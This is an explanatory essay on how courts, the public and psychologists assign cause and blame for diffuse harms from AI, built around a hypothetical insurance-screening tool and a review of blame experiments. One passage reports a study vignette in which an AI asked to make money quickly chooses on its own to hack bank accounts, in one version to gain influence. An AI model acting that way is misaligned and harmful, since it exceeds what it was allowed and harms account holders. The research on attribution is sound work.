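# How publics and institutions assign blame for diffuse harms from AI

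## What attributing a harm means, and what makes a harm diffuse

To attribute a harm is to judge what caused it and who should answer for it. Courts, journalists, regulators, companies investigating their own failures and the people harmed all make these judgements. Attribution is easiest when the harm is a distinct event, such as a car crash. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause some harms of this kind, but they can also cause diffuse harms, which spread so thinly over many people, contributors or years that no single case clearly shows the cause. For example, an AI tool that helps decide loan or job applications may make slightly more mistakes than the process it replaced, and the people rejected will usually have no way of knowing.

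*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) points out that bad outcomes mostly come from a mixture of human habits, system failures and other people's inattention, and that to attribute a harm, society has to choose which of these to pursue before anyone reaches questions of proof. The paper mentions two American teenagers who died by suicide after forming intense attachments to chatbots. Their families blamed the chatbots and sued the companies that made them. Parental oversight and the authorities' role in protecting minors are also causal factors, and a court hearing such a case would examine some of these factors closely and barely look at others.

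### Cause, blame and payment

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who lost his ship. As the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells it, the captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and the narrator adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths. These statements do not contradict one another, because "responsible" means something different in each. For harms from AI, it helps to ask three separate questions: what caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, and who must pay.

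Lawyers in the English-speaking world usually begin on the causal question with the but-for test. An act is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test picks out acts that made a difference, but it includes far too many of them. After a shipwreck, the storm, the captain, the shipbuilder and whoever hired the captain might all pass. The test also fails when two people each do enough to cause the same harm, because the other's act would have caused it anyway. Courts hold both liable regardless. To exclude some but-for causes, the law adds a second requirement, "proximate cause", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes as lacking any crisp definition. Judges say that the cause must be direct, or not too remote, or that the harm must have been foreseeable, and they treat these different standards as interchangeable. Despite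 its name, a proximate cause need not be the nearest one in time or place.

Blame requires more than causation. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), by Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, gives the example of a visitor who knocks over and breaks a Ming vase. If a child ran into him and made him stumble, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind a door he was opening, he did not know it was there. In both cases he helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame for it. The owner may still fairly ask him what happened, and may blame him only if his answer is poor. Duff calls this duty to explain answerability. It means that people can demand an explanation from a company whose AI system hurt someone by accident without first showing that the company did anything wrong.

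People and companies may have to pay for harms that they did not cause or are not to blame for. An insurer pays for a flood that it did not cause. Under strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness, a manufacturer may have to compensate a customer even though it took every reasonable care. European product liability law, for instance, imposes this duty partly to put the cost on whoever in the supply chain can best reduce the harm and insure against it. A criminal conviction, unlike a duty to compensate, also condemns the person. In England it is an offence to be "found drunk in any highway", even for a man whom police officers carried there, and Duff thinks convicting him is plainly unjust unless he got drunk voluntarily.

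### A robot arm and a screening tool

If a robot arm in a warehouse swings round and breaks a worker's shoulder, there is one victim, one machine and a known time of injury. The worker was fine a minute earlier, so the cause is clear without statistics.

Blame and compensation may still be hard to settle when the machine that caused the harm is known. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, describes a similar case in which a household robot injures an infant while cleaning. The robot had never hurt anyone in a huge number of tests, and no one can discover why it did so now; it may have mistaken the child for rubbish. The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, though negligence law can treat even a very small risk as foreseeable and doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the exact mechanism. But if the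 makers took all reasonable precautions, they may not have breached any duty. The family could then know which machine hurt their child and still have no successful claim in negligence.

With a diffuse harm, even the cause is hard to establish. In a hypothetical country, insurers handle 1,000,000 valid claims a year, and their human reviewers wrongly refuse 4 percent of them, or 40,000. The insurers then adopt AI screening tools from three vendors. The tools flag doubtful claims, and a reviewer signs every refusal. Wrongful refusals rise to 5 percent, or 50,000. If nothing else changed that year and the tools prevented no wrongful refusals, they account for the additional 10,000. No wrongly refused claimant can tell whether their refusal is one of these, although the chance is one in five on average.

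The three questions have different answers here. The reviewers' signatures are but-for causes of all 50,000 wrongful refusals, because no refusal goes out without one. The tools are but-for causes of only 10,000, and nobody can tell which ones. The insurer owes the claimant the money regardless of who made the mistake. Who deserves the blame is far from settled, and the signature on the refusal letter is poor evidence for deciding it.

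Five features make a harm like this diffuse.

1. The effect on each person is small. That can mean a slight loss for everyone or a slightly higher risk of a serious loss. A claimant who gets a wrongful refusal loses the whole payout, but the tools raised each claimant's risk of one by just a single percentage point.
2. There are many contributors. Galvin and Harris (2014) use driving as their example: one car journey does no serious harm to the climate, and millions of them together do a great deal. In the insurance case the contributors include three vendors, all the insurers that bought from them and a large number of reviewers, most of whom made only a few of the extra mistakes.
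3. The harm takes time to appear. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule. Over many sessions the replies might make it harder for the person to consider any other view, and no single one of them would look like the moment when the harm occurred.
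4. Nothing about the harm points to its cause. A refusal that began with a tool's false flag reads just like one that began with a tired reviewer.
5. There is no comparison in view. The injured warehouse worker can compare before and after. A claimant cannot see what would have happened to the same claim without the tool, and even the insurer would see the rise from 4 to 5 percent only if someone went back and checked the refused claims.

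These five features are matters of degree, and few cases have all of them in full. The insurance example involves little delay, since the refusal letter arrives promptly and only the pattern takes time to emerge. Together, though, the features make a harm very hard to see. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the harms least likely to enter a public record with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No one affected can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the problem.

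A harm that is visible only in aggregate can still fall on individuals, which makes it different from a harm that exists only in aggregate. The codebook behind *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, puts a wrong output that hurts the person it concerns under "capability". It puts a harm that exists only in aggregate under "systemic", the category for damage to things like labour markets and institutions. The extra refusals belong under "capability" because ten thousand actual people did not get their money, even though the evidence for this is statistical.

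### The chain from developer to affected person

Several parties usually come between the first design decision and the person who gets hurt. The developer builds the AI system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user operates or prompts it. In the insurance example, these are the vendors, the insurers and the reviewers, and the claimant is a separate party. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, distinguish people harmed as users from "participants", who meet an AI system only because they were doing something else, such as applying for a job. Claimants are participants because they wanted an insurance payment and may not even know that a screening tool exists.

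Real chains are longer. The Law Commission lists steps for collecting data, training a model, building software around it, adapting it to a specific task (fine-tuning), testing it, releasing it and monitoring it. A different company may do each step, possibly in a different country, or one company may do most of them. The Commission gives the example of a hospital diagnostic system. The healthcare provider can stop using the system immediately but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the fine-tuning data may have shaped the results considerably, though it has no contact with patients.

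The party that is easiest to see may not be the one with the most influence. The reviewer who signs the letter is the nearest actor, the visible person or body closest to the harm in time and place. The vendor, the executive who bought the tool and the regulator who allowed it are upstream actors, who shaped the outcome earlier and out of sight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full details of how they manage risk.

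### When an attribution is an error

Calling an attribution mistaken requires a standard for correct attribution. A reasonable standard considers four factors: how much difference a party made to the outcome (contribution), whether it could have prevented the harm (control), whether it knew or should have known that harm might follow (foresight), and whether it had an obligation to protect the people affected (duty). An attribution error is a gap between the blame a party receives and the blame these four factors would justify.

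Control and foresight are Duff's two conditions for blame, under which the man who broke the vase was excused. Contribution comes in degrees, and courts weigh the strength of the causal connection, along with fault, when they divide damages among several parties. Duty is included mainly to cover omissions. The law does not usually hold people liable for failing to prevent a harm, but it does when they had a special role, had undertaken to help or had created the danger themselves. Without duty on the list, a regulator who never examined the screening tools would escape blame by doing nothing.

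The standard doesn't specify how to weigh the four parts, and careful people will disagree about middling cases. It is more useful in extreme cases. Two reviewers might each sign the same kind of wrongful refusal. One has twenty minutes for each file and full authority to overrule the tool, but doesn't bother to open the attachments. The other has ninety seconds, a target for agreeing with the tool and no information about how often it is wrong. They contributed equally and had the same duty to the claimant, but the first reviewer deserves a good deal of blame and the second very little.

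The nearest actor, then, is sometimes the right one to blame. The Law Commission notes that there are now numerous examples of lawyers who used AI for legal research and cited cases that do not exist. The AI system made up the cases, but the lawyers could have looked them up, and checking what they tell a court is their job. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies to harms from AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the taskforce concluded that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, while developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not have foreseen. Both conclusions fit the four-part standard fairly well. A strict liability rule that made a careful developer pay would fit it too, because being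 liable under such a rule does not imply wrongdoing.

People misattribute harm in three ways: they blame the wrong party, blame nobody, or blame a technology for harm it did not cause.

In the insurance example, the reviewer with ninety seconds is the person most likely to be wrongly blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a human with little control takes the blame for an automated system's failure. A campaign against the vendor would also have the wrong target if the vendor had supplied a sound tool with clear warnings and the insurer had then set it to flag twice as many claims as the vendor advised.

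Blame may also fall on nobody. Philosophers call one version of this the problem of many hands. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Ibo van de Poel and co-authors define it as a situation in which one can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual in it responsible. The legal counterpart is a "liability gap", where no person or company is liable for what an AI system did. People disagree about how often this will happen. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, considers the gap more theoretical than real. According to the Law Gazette, he noted that courts have dealt with difficult cases of causation before, for example in claims over mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. He also said that in practice someone has decided to use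 the AI system, and that this use causes the harm in most real examples. Knowing who deployed the machine helps the worker with the broken shoulder. It helps much less with the extra 10,000 refusals, where everybody knows who deployed the tools but no claimant can show that a tool made the difference. It is not always an error for nobody to be liable. Some harms happen although everyone took proper care, and the Law Commission observes that the law already leaves many harms without a liable party.

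Identifying the parties does not guarantee that anyone answers for the harm. Richards and colleagues reviewed 962 incidents in a public database and found that many in which a big technology company both developed and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for action followed incidents whose makers nobody could identify, mostly deepfakes. The database relies on news reports, so these patterns may not hold for AI harms in general.

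Blaming a technology for harm it did not cause is just as much an error, but it gets less attention. Suppose someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot. The chatbot may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely, or both. Li and colleagues stress that timing alone cannot show which. Some studies of AI companions have found that people feel less lonely for a while after using them. In the insurance example, if the insurers had also halved the reviewers' time per file in the month the tools arrived, the tools might be blamed for an increase they did not cause. Even if they caused all of the increase, a newspaper that blamed them for 50,000 wrongful refusals would be wrong about 40,000. Insurers could respond to the outcry by switching the tools off, and those 40,000 people a year would still not get paid.

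## How people choose a cause and someone to blame

Under the but-for test, an event has far more causes than people want in an explanation. A house fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people who explain a fire mention the dropped cigarette or the short circuit, not the oxygen. Psychologists call this narrowing "cause selection". It matters for blame because a party that nobody picks out as a cause is unlikely to face questions about its conduct.

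The fire example comes from *Causation in the Law*, in which Hart and the legal scholar Tony Honoré tried to work out what ordinary people mean by "the cause". Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, restates their answer as two principles and argues that later experiments support both. The first principle is that people pick out whatever was abnormal, meaning whatever departed from the usual course of events. What counts as usual depends on the setting and on human habit. If a fire starts in a laboratory that takes care to keep oxygen out, people might well say oxygen caused it. The second principle is that people favour a free and deliberate human act over the other necessary conditions, even when the act was predictable. If a tenant leaves a door unlocked and a burglar walks in, people treat the burglar as the cause of the loss.

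English judges often say they use common sense to choose among but-for causes. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton calls such appeals "an empty slogan", and Hart and Honoré did rely on little more than their own sense of how people use words. Psychologists have since measured how people choose causes.

### Closeness, rules and foresight

Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate events in sequences that ended badly, both as causes and for blame. Participants rated later events higher than earlier ones on both measures, and intentional acts higher than unintentional acts and physical events. In a second experiment, foreseeability had a strong effect, with people rating an act as more causal when its harm was more foreseeable. Foreseeability doesn't change what an act physically contributes to the harm, so people's causal ratings seem to include some blame.

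Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) separated the effect of closeness in time from that of rule-breaking in *The good, the bad, and the timely*. In their story, Alice and Zoe work for the same company, and neither knows that the central computer sends an empty email whenever two people are logged in at once. Each participant read one of 18 versions of the story, and 1,283 participants answered a single question about who caused the email. When the two women logged in at the same moment, 81.5 percent said both did. When one logged in half an hour after the other, only 39.5 percent said both, and 43.9 percent named the later woman alone.

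Other versions added a company rule that Alice could log in only in the mornings and Zoe only in the afternoons. When Zoe broke the rule by logging in one morning and Alice logged in after her, 62.7 percent named Zoe alone and 14.7 percent named Alice alone. When Zoe broke the rule and both logged in together, 80.4 percent named Zoe alone. This suggests that being last still mattered when only the earlier person had broken a rule, but only a little.

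The company made its rule to keep someone free to answer the phone. Although the rule had nothing to do with emails, breaking it still made Zoe look like the cause. If people reason this way about companies, an upstream actor can attract attention for a bad reason, despite its distance from the harm. For example, a vendor that had broken an unrelated privacy rule might look more like the cause of wrongful insurance refusals than an equally faulty vendor with a clean record.

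The experiment also suggests why people may blame nobody. In some versions, no one broke a rule, but the double log-in deleted important customer emails. When the log-ins were simultaneous, the share answering "neither" rose from 11.1 percent for the harmless email to 43.2 percent for the deletion. Reuter and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to attribute a bad result to someone who neither intended nor foresaw it, but they did not test that explanation.

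People also consider whether the outcome would have followed anyway. In *Blame and praise: Responsibility attribution patterns in decision chains* (2024), five voters decided one after another how to split money between themselves and five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter. The recipients responded mostly to how each person had voted and to whether that vote was pivotal, meaning it could change the result. Carro and Lagnado's review of the field lists a related factor, robustness, which depends on how easily something could have broken the link between the act and the harm.

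### Tracing harm back to the person who started it

People are less likely to name the act closest to the outcome as its cause when that act depends on earlier ones. If a family's fish can take only one feeding a day, and the mother, the children and the father each feed it without knowing about the others, people tend to name the last feeding as the cause of its death. With a row of dominoes, they tend to name the first push. Reuter and colleagues cite the psychologist Barbara Spellman's explanation that people choose the event that most raised the probability of the outcome. The third feeding makes the fish much more likely to die, whereas the last domino was going to fall anyway.

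Behaviour can spread when people copy one another. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) reports four experiments, with 1,777 participants in total, on sequences of connected human actions that end in harm. Participants traced the cause back to the second degree of separation (roughly, from the person who did the damage to the one they had copied, and then to the one that person had copied), and they based blame on this causal link. They also took account of junctions, where one person's act spreads to several others, and blamed the initiator more when the cascade had worse consequences. *The responsibility of setting a bad example*, from the same line of research, also found that people blame someone who sets a bad example for what imitators then do.

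So people don't always stop at the nearest actor when they assign blame. But tracing blame back two steps would not get far along many AI supply chains. From a reviewer, it might reach the insurer and then the vendor, but not the company that trained the vendor's model. People also have to know that the links exist. An observer can connect a copied act to the original because the two are similar, but a refusal letter may not resemble anything the vendor did.

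### The Path Model of Blame

People can name the cause of a harm without blaming anyone for it. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe the steps from identifying a cause to assigning blame, which they call the Path Model of Blame. They distinguish blame from anger, which people can feel about the weather, and from the judgement that an act was wrong. People can call an act wrong without being able to say why, but it is much less acceptable to blame someone without giving grounds. They argue that this social demand for grounds also shapes private judgement.

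Suppose a man comes home to a flooded kitchen. Before he can blame anyone, he has to notice an event that violates a norm, in this case the flood. He then asks whether an agent, a person or group, caused it. If a pipe burst in a freak frost, he may be furious, but he has no one to blame. If his upstairs neighbour left a tap running, she is the agent, and he asks whether she did it on purpose.

If the neighbour flooded him deliberately, he considers her reasons. He blames her more if she acted out of spite, and may not blame her at all if she was putting out a fire. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) discuss a real case of this kind, in which police marksmen caused a barrister's death but escaped legal responsibility because they had fired in reasonable defence of themselves or others. If the neighbour left the tap on by accident, he asks instead whether she should have prevented the flood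 (obligation) and whether she could have (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the flood and being physically able to stop it. He therefore blames her if she forgot the tap, but not if she collapsed while the bath was filling.

Under the Path Model, people can skip steps when they already have the relevant information. If a dog bites a child in a park, people immediately look for the owner, because they already know that owners have an obligation to control their dogs. When people lack the facts, the model predicts that they will look for them in a particular order. Malle and colleagues describe experiments from their own laboratory in which participants read about bad events and could ask any questions. Participants asked mainly about who or what caused the event. Once they knew that, they asked mainly whether the act was intentional and, if it was, about the reasons for it. For unintentional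 events, they often asked whether anyone could have prevented the harm, but they also asked about background details and other people's involvement. In a version that offered set pieces of information, the same order appeared even when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse each one.

Another test used sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident. Participants judged Eric and then learned either his reasons for breaking her arm or whether he could have avoided it. They took longer to revise their judgement when they learned his reasons, which meant switching from the accidental path to the intentional one.

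There is less evidence on obligation, because most experimenters write stories in which the obligation is obvious. Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, however, found that both obligation and capacity mattered in a story about an AI app that misidentified a poisonous mushroom. Obligation is also the hardest step to settle for a diffuse harm, because it is often unclear who was supposed to be watching for it.

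### When the wish to blame comes first

In *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) contrast two views of when people blame, and try to integrate both in their own model. On "blame-late" accounts, people work out what was in someone's mind before they blame them, while on "blame-early" accounts they blame first. The most explicit blame-early account is Alicke's culpable control model, from *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (2000).

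In Alicke's model, people assess whether someone acted freely, caused the harm and foresaw it. But they also react to the event and the people in it, often with little awareness, and a negative reaction makes them want to blame. They then exaggerate how much control the disliked person had, accept weaker evidence, or look for facts that support the blame. Alicke calls this blame validation. It makes blame the default, and people who later learn of mitigating circumstances often reduce their blame too little.

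In a 1992 experiment by Alicke, participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. They judged him to be more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. Lagnado and Channon found that foreseeability raised ratings of cause, and they thought this fitted Alicke's theory of culpable control better than a rival theory in which people judge cause before blame.

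Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have reasonably inferred that a man with cocaine to hide might drive faster and pay less attention to the road. The experiment did not measure whether they assumed this. Malle and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which the severity of an outcome correlated only weakly with blame, at 0.17. In four of their own studies, people were about as ready to reduce blame after hearing mitigating facts as to increase it after hearing aggravating ones, whereas a desire to blame should have made them slower to reduce it. The case of the deleted customer emails is also hard for culpable control to explain, since a worse outcome made people less willing to name a cause.

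It seems unlikely, then, that people generally start out wanting a culprit and distort the facts to find one. The narrower claim that disliking a particular party affects how people see its causal role is harder to dismiss. Alicke and a colleague found that participants blamed a man more for accidentally punching a woman during a fight with someone else when he was dislikeable, although Malle and colleagues argue that his rudeness earlier that day may have given participants reason to doubt his motives in the fight. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the Path Model, suggests that the influence may also run both ways, with people going back and forth between blame, cause and thoughts about what might have happened instead.

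If the Path Model is right, telling the public that a reviewer had ninety seconds per file should shift blame away from the reviewer. On Alicke's account, people who already detest the insurer, or AI, will interpret that fact to fit the blame they have already assigned.

### Character and circumstances

A better-known idea in psychology also predicts that people will blame the reviewer too much. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew the writers had not chosen their side, they judged those who wrote for Castro to be more sympathetic to him than those who wrote against him. Lee Ross later gave the name "fundamental attribution error" to this tendency to attribute too much of what others do to character and too little to circumstances. A claimant who makes this error will see a careless reviewer and overlook the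 ninety seconds.

Critics doubt that the fundamental attribution error is as general as its name implies. In 2006 Malle pooled 173 studies of a closely related claim, that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character, and found almost no difference on average. Calling the tendency an error is also questionable, because a fluent defence of Castro may be weak evidence that the writer sympathises with him, even if the writer was told to take that side. An experiment can show a mistake only if it establishes what the right inference would have been.

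A study by the legal scholar Janice Nadler, which Malle and colleagues discuss, may be more useful here. Nadler varied the character of a person who had caused harm. Character affected blame when each participant read about one person, but not when participants compared a good and a bad character who had caused the same harm. Malle and colleagues suggest that the comparison helped people see which factors made a difference. A claimant with one letter from one reviewer cannot make such a comparison, but the insurer can, because it has hundreds of reviewers making similar mistakes under the same time limit.

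### The refused claims

In these experiments, the experimenters told participants that something had gone wrong, so participants did not have to discover it themselves. The Path Model's implications for the insurance example are therefore inferences from theory, not experimental findings.

The process stalls at the first step, noticing a norm violation. The tools caused a rise in wrongful refusals, but each claimant sees only their own refusal, and insurers refuse claims every day. Many claimants will assume that they misread their policy, so they will see no violation to blame anyone for. The tools also become harder to identify as a cause the longer insurers use them. Under Hart and Honoré's principle of abnormality, people pick out unusual conditions as causes, which is why they don't usually blame a fire on oxygen, and after a few years automated screening is an equally ordinary part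 of a claim.

Some claimants will know that their claim was valid. They notice a single wrongful refusal, not the increase in such refusals, and when they look for who caused it, they find the reviewer's signature on the letter. They will probably assume that the refusal was a mistake, so the next questions are whether the reviewer had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. The reviewer obviously had an obligation to read the file, and nothing in the letter suggests that reading it properly was impossible. Claimants therefore blame the reviewer, without malice or faulty logic. They might also ask who else was involved, as participants did with unintentional events, but the letter doesn't mention a vendor or a target for how often reviewers should agree with the tool.

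If a journalist then reveals that the insurers use AI, the same habits could lead readers to the opposite mistake. The tool is now the unusual part of the story, so readers may blame it for every wrongful refusal, even those that happened because reviewers were given less time per file. Tired, rushed office workers are familiar, which makes them easy to leave out of the explanation.

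## Experiments on blame shared between people and AI systems

To study how people assign blame when a person and an AI system both contribute to a harm, psychologists write short stories, called vignettes, about such cases. They change one detail for some participants and compare the ratings. The results look contradictory. Carro and Lagnado list earlier studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, blamed a robot less than a person or a corporation for the same farming decision, and judged humans and AI about equally in health care. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what the person and the machine did in each story, and some comes from how the researchers asked the question.

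### When the person and the machine both fail

Awad and Levine (2020) wrote stories about cars with two drivers, a main driver who steers and a second driver who watches and can take over. Each driver could be a human or a machine, and the car always killed a pedestrian. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

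In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first study, with 786 participants, a mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating, and whether that driver was human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. The human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's, mainly because people judged a machine less harshly when it shared control with a human. A machine in the main driver's role averaged 57 when a human was supposed to watch it and 68 when another machine was, although it drove the same way in both cases. Surprisingly, the second driver didn't consistently attract more blame for having the last chance to prevent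 the death, even though people in other experiments often favour the latest cause.

In later studies, the 17-point gap fell to about 11 points when 375 people read the story as a newspaper article, and to 2.6 points in a nationally representative US sample of 2,000. Blame for the machine still averaged about 66 out of 100 in that sample. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when driver and car both err, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence of that.

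Another kind of shared failure occurs when a machine hands control to a person and something then goes wrong. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022), Avery gave 30 people sixteen reports of accidents in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. Participants marked who was at fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), and the average was 12.5. With new participants, the average was again 12.5 when Avery replaced "the AI" on the scale with its developers, and 15.4 when she replaced it with the company that created it. Avery uses the term "fumble bias" for the tendency to assign most of the fault to the person who receives the handoff, even when that person had little chance of coping.

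Some of this blame may be fair, because in some reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash. But the average was below 28 for all sixteen reports, including those in which the crash came within moments or minutes of the handoff.

Avery's second experiment is a better test of bias because it includes a human comparison. All 130 participants read about a judge who accepted a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. Researchers auditing the court later suspected racial bias. On a scale where 0 meant definitely the judge, the average answer was 37.6 when the recommendation came from an AI and 46.8, close to an even split, when it came from a human expert. Participants therefore blamed the judge about nine points more for accepting the same bad advice from an AI.

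In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read about research on why people perform badly after handoffs: they stop paying attention, lose skills and trust the machine too much. The average moved from 38.3 to 49.4, and readers of the research no longer blamed the judge more than the AI. The Path Model of Blame would predict this, since the research concerns the judge's capacity to prevent the mistake. However, the text stated outright that handoffs set people up to fail, while a jury would probably hear a lawyer argue the opposite.

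### Who chose the harmful act

Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself. In their first study, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asked a general-purpose AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decided on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 80.4 on average as a cause and Brown 42.2. The average blame ratings were 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown.

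The second study had about 160 new participants. Some read that Brown had explicitly told the AI to hack the bank, and they rated Brown above the AI, reversing the earlier order. Brown averaged 82 as a cause and the AI 62, and the gap was much wider for blame, at 87 to 47. The AI carried out the same theft in both versions, and its actions led just as directly to the losses. Others read that the AI had chosen the goal as well as the method, seeking money to gain more influence. Its ratings were almost the same as when it had chosen only the method.

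Carro and Lagnado then repeated the experiment with the roles swapped and another 160 people. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it, participants gave him an average blame rating of 87 and the AI 57. Brown got the same blame for carrying out the order as he had for giving it. The AI had averaged only 47 when it carried out the order.

In the last version, the AI told Brown only to make money quickly, and hacking was his own idea. Blame ratings averaged 94 for Brown and 26 for the AI. When Brown made the innocent request and the AI thought of hacking, the AI averaged 74 and Brown 50. People gave an innocent human instructor about twice as much blame as an innocent AI instructor. Judged by control and foresight, 50 looks high for someone who never suggested a crime, although a person who gives a powerful system a vague instruction perhaps bears some blame.

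Carro and Lagnado favour autonomy as the explanation. A person can refuse an order, so a person who obeys seems to share the intention behind it, whereas an AI that obeys seems more like a tool. They did not measure how much control participants thought each party had, so this remains an interpretation.

In the first two of three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), participants blamed whoever broke a norm more than whoever followed one, and the increase was the same for humans and machines. The three studies had 628 participants in total and used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In these stories, a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other.

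This agrees with Awad and Levine's results for crashes in which only one driver made a mistake. The experiments are fairly consistent with the idea that people look first for a wrongdoer. When exactly one party has clearly done wrong, that party gets most of the blame, whether human or machine. The human tends to get more when both have done wrong. Brown's 50 points for an innocent request suggest that being in charge also matters. That would explain why the difference disappears when nobody is in charge of anyone else.

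### Sharing a job with an AI system

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, on how people assign responsibility when they know a team made a mistake but not which member made it. In each story, a human processed bank loans in a two-member team with either another human or an AI system. An internal investigation found the team at fault, and participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members.

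In the first experiment, 302 people imagined that their own team had discriminated against loan applicants. They gave themselves 47.8 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. In the third experiment, 296 people imagined that their team had lent clients more than they could repay. They gave themselves 58.9 with an AI teammate and 48.5 with a colleague.

In the second experiment, 602 people judged someone else, an employee whose team had made a mistake. When the team had falsified clients' financial information, the employee's average share of the blame was about 65 if paired with an AI and 51 if paired with a colleague. When the team had only misnumbered some files, which made another team work overtime, the averages were 65 and 54, so the seriousness of the mistake made almost no difference. In the fourth experiment, 601 people read about discrimination by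 a team that included either themselves or someone called Jo. Replacing the colleague with an AI raised the share of the blame they gave themselves from 45.3 to 55.6, and the share they gave Jo from 55.1 to 64.1.

Across the experiments, people assigned a human between 7 and 14 more points of responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. But they didn't always assign the human most of the responsibility. In the first experiment, participants with an AI teammate assigned themselves slightly less than half.

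In Nyilasy and colleagues' second experiment, participants thought the employee had more autonomy than the AI, and this accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the employee's share rose on average. In the fourth experiment, participants thought an AI teammate was much less able than a human colleague to do things such as make plans and tell right from wrong, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility. Avery had proposed a related explanation based on the bail study, where participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100 and the judge's at 63. Parties with a higher moral capacity also tended to get more fault. But that analysis pooled humans and machines, so any other difference between them could have produced the same correlation.

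The extra responsibility may not be an attribution error. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants had no reason to prefer either member and should have split responsibility evenly, but that seems too strong. A participant might reasonably assume that a bank employee can overrule software but not the reverse. The slider also had only two ends, so anyone who thought that the bank was at fault, or that a computer cannot be responsible for anything, could not answer accurately.

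### Overrides and other forms of control

Many companies that automate a decision let a person overrule it. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) summarises a series of experiments from the journal *Cognition* on how this affects blame. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into another car and badly hurt both drivers. Participants told that the car had a manual mode, which its owner had chosen not to use, condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable than those told it had none. The researchers found the same pattern with a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and an AI that picked investments.

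The override moved some of the blame, but in all of these stories participants still considered the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the person. Dinerstein gives only the direction of each result, so the size of the shift is unclear.

A further experiment, with 454 Americans, tested why the override matters. A manual mode made the person seem more of a cause of the accident and made it easier to imagine the person preventing it, even when participants read that the AI was less likely than humans to make mistakes. Although a manual mode would expose them to more blame, most of the 97 Americans in another survey wanted one, even if it raised the price of the car by 10 percent and the car drove better without it.

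Legal and academic debate about human oversight often distinguishes a person who must approve each decision ("in the loop") from one who watches and steps in if necessary ("on the loop"). *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a short conference paper, tested whether ordinary people care about this difference. In its first experiment, 260 people read about an AI triage system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, and the patient died. They judged the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve the system's decisions or could only step in. Her rating changed sharply, presumably downwards, when nobody oversaw the system after its launch. Ratings of the AI were practically the same in all three versions.

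If people generally judge this way, an insurer that stopped requiring a signature on every refusal would not reduce the blame its reviewers face, as long as they could still intervene.

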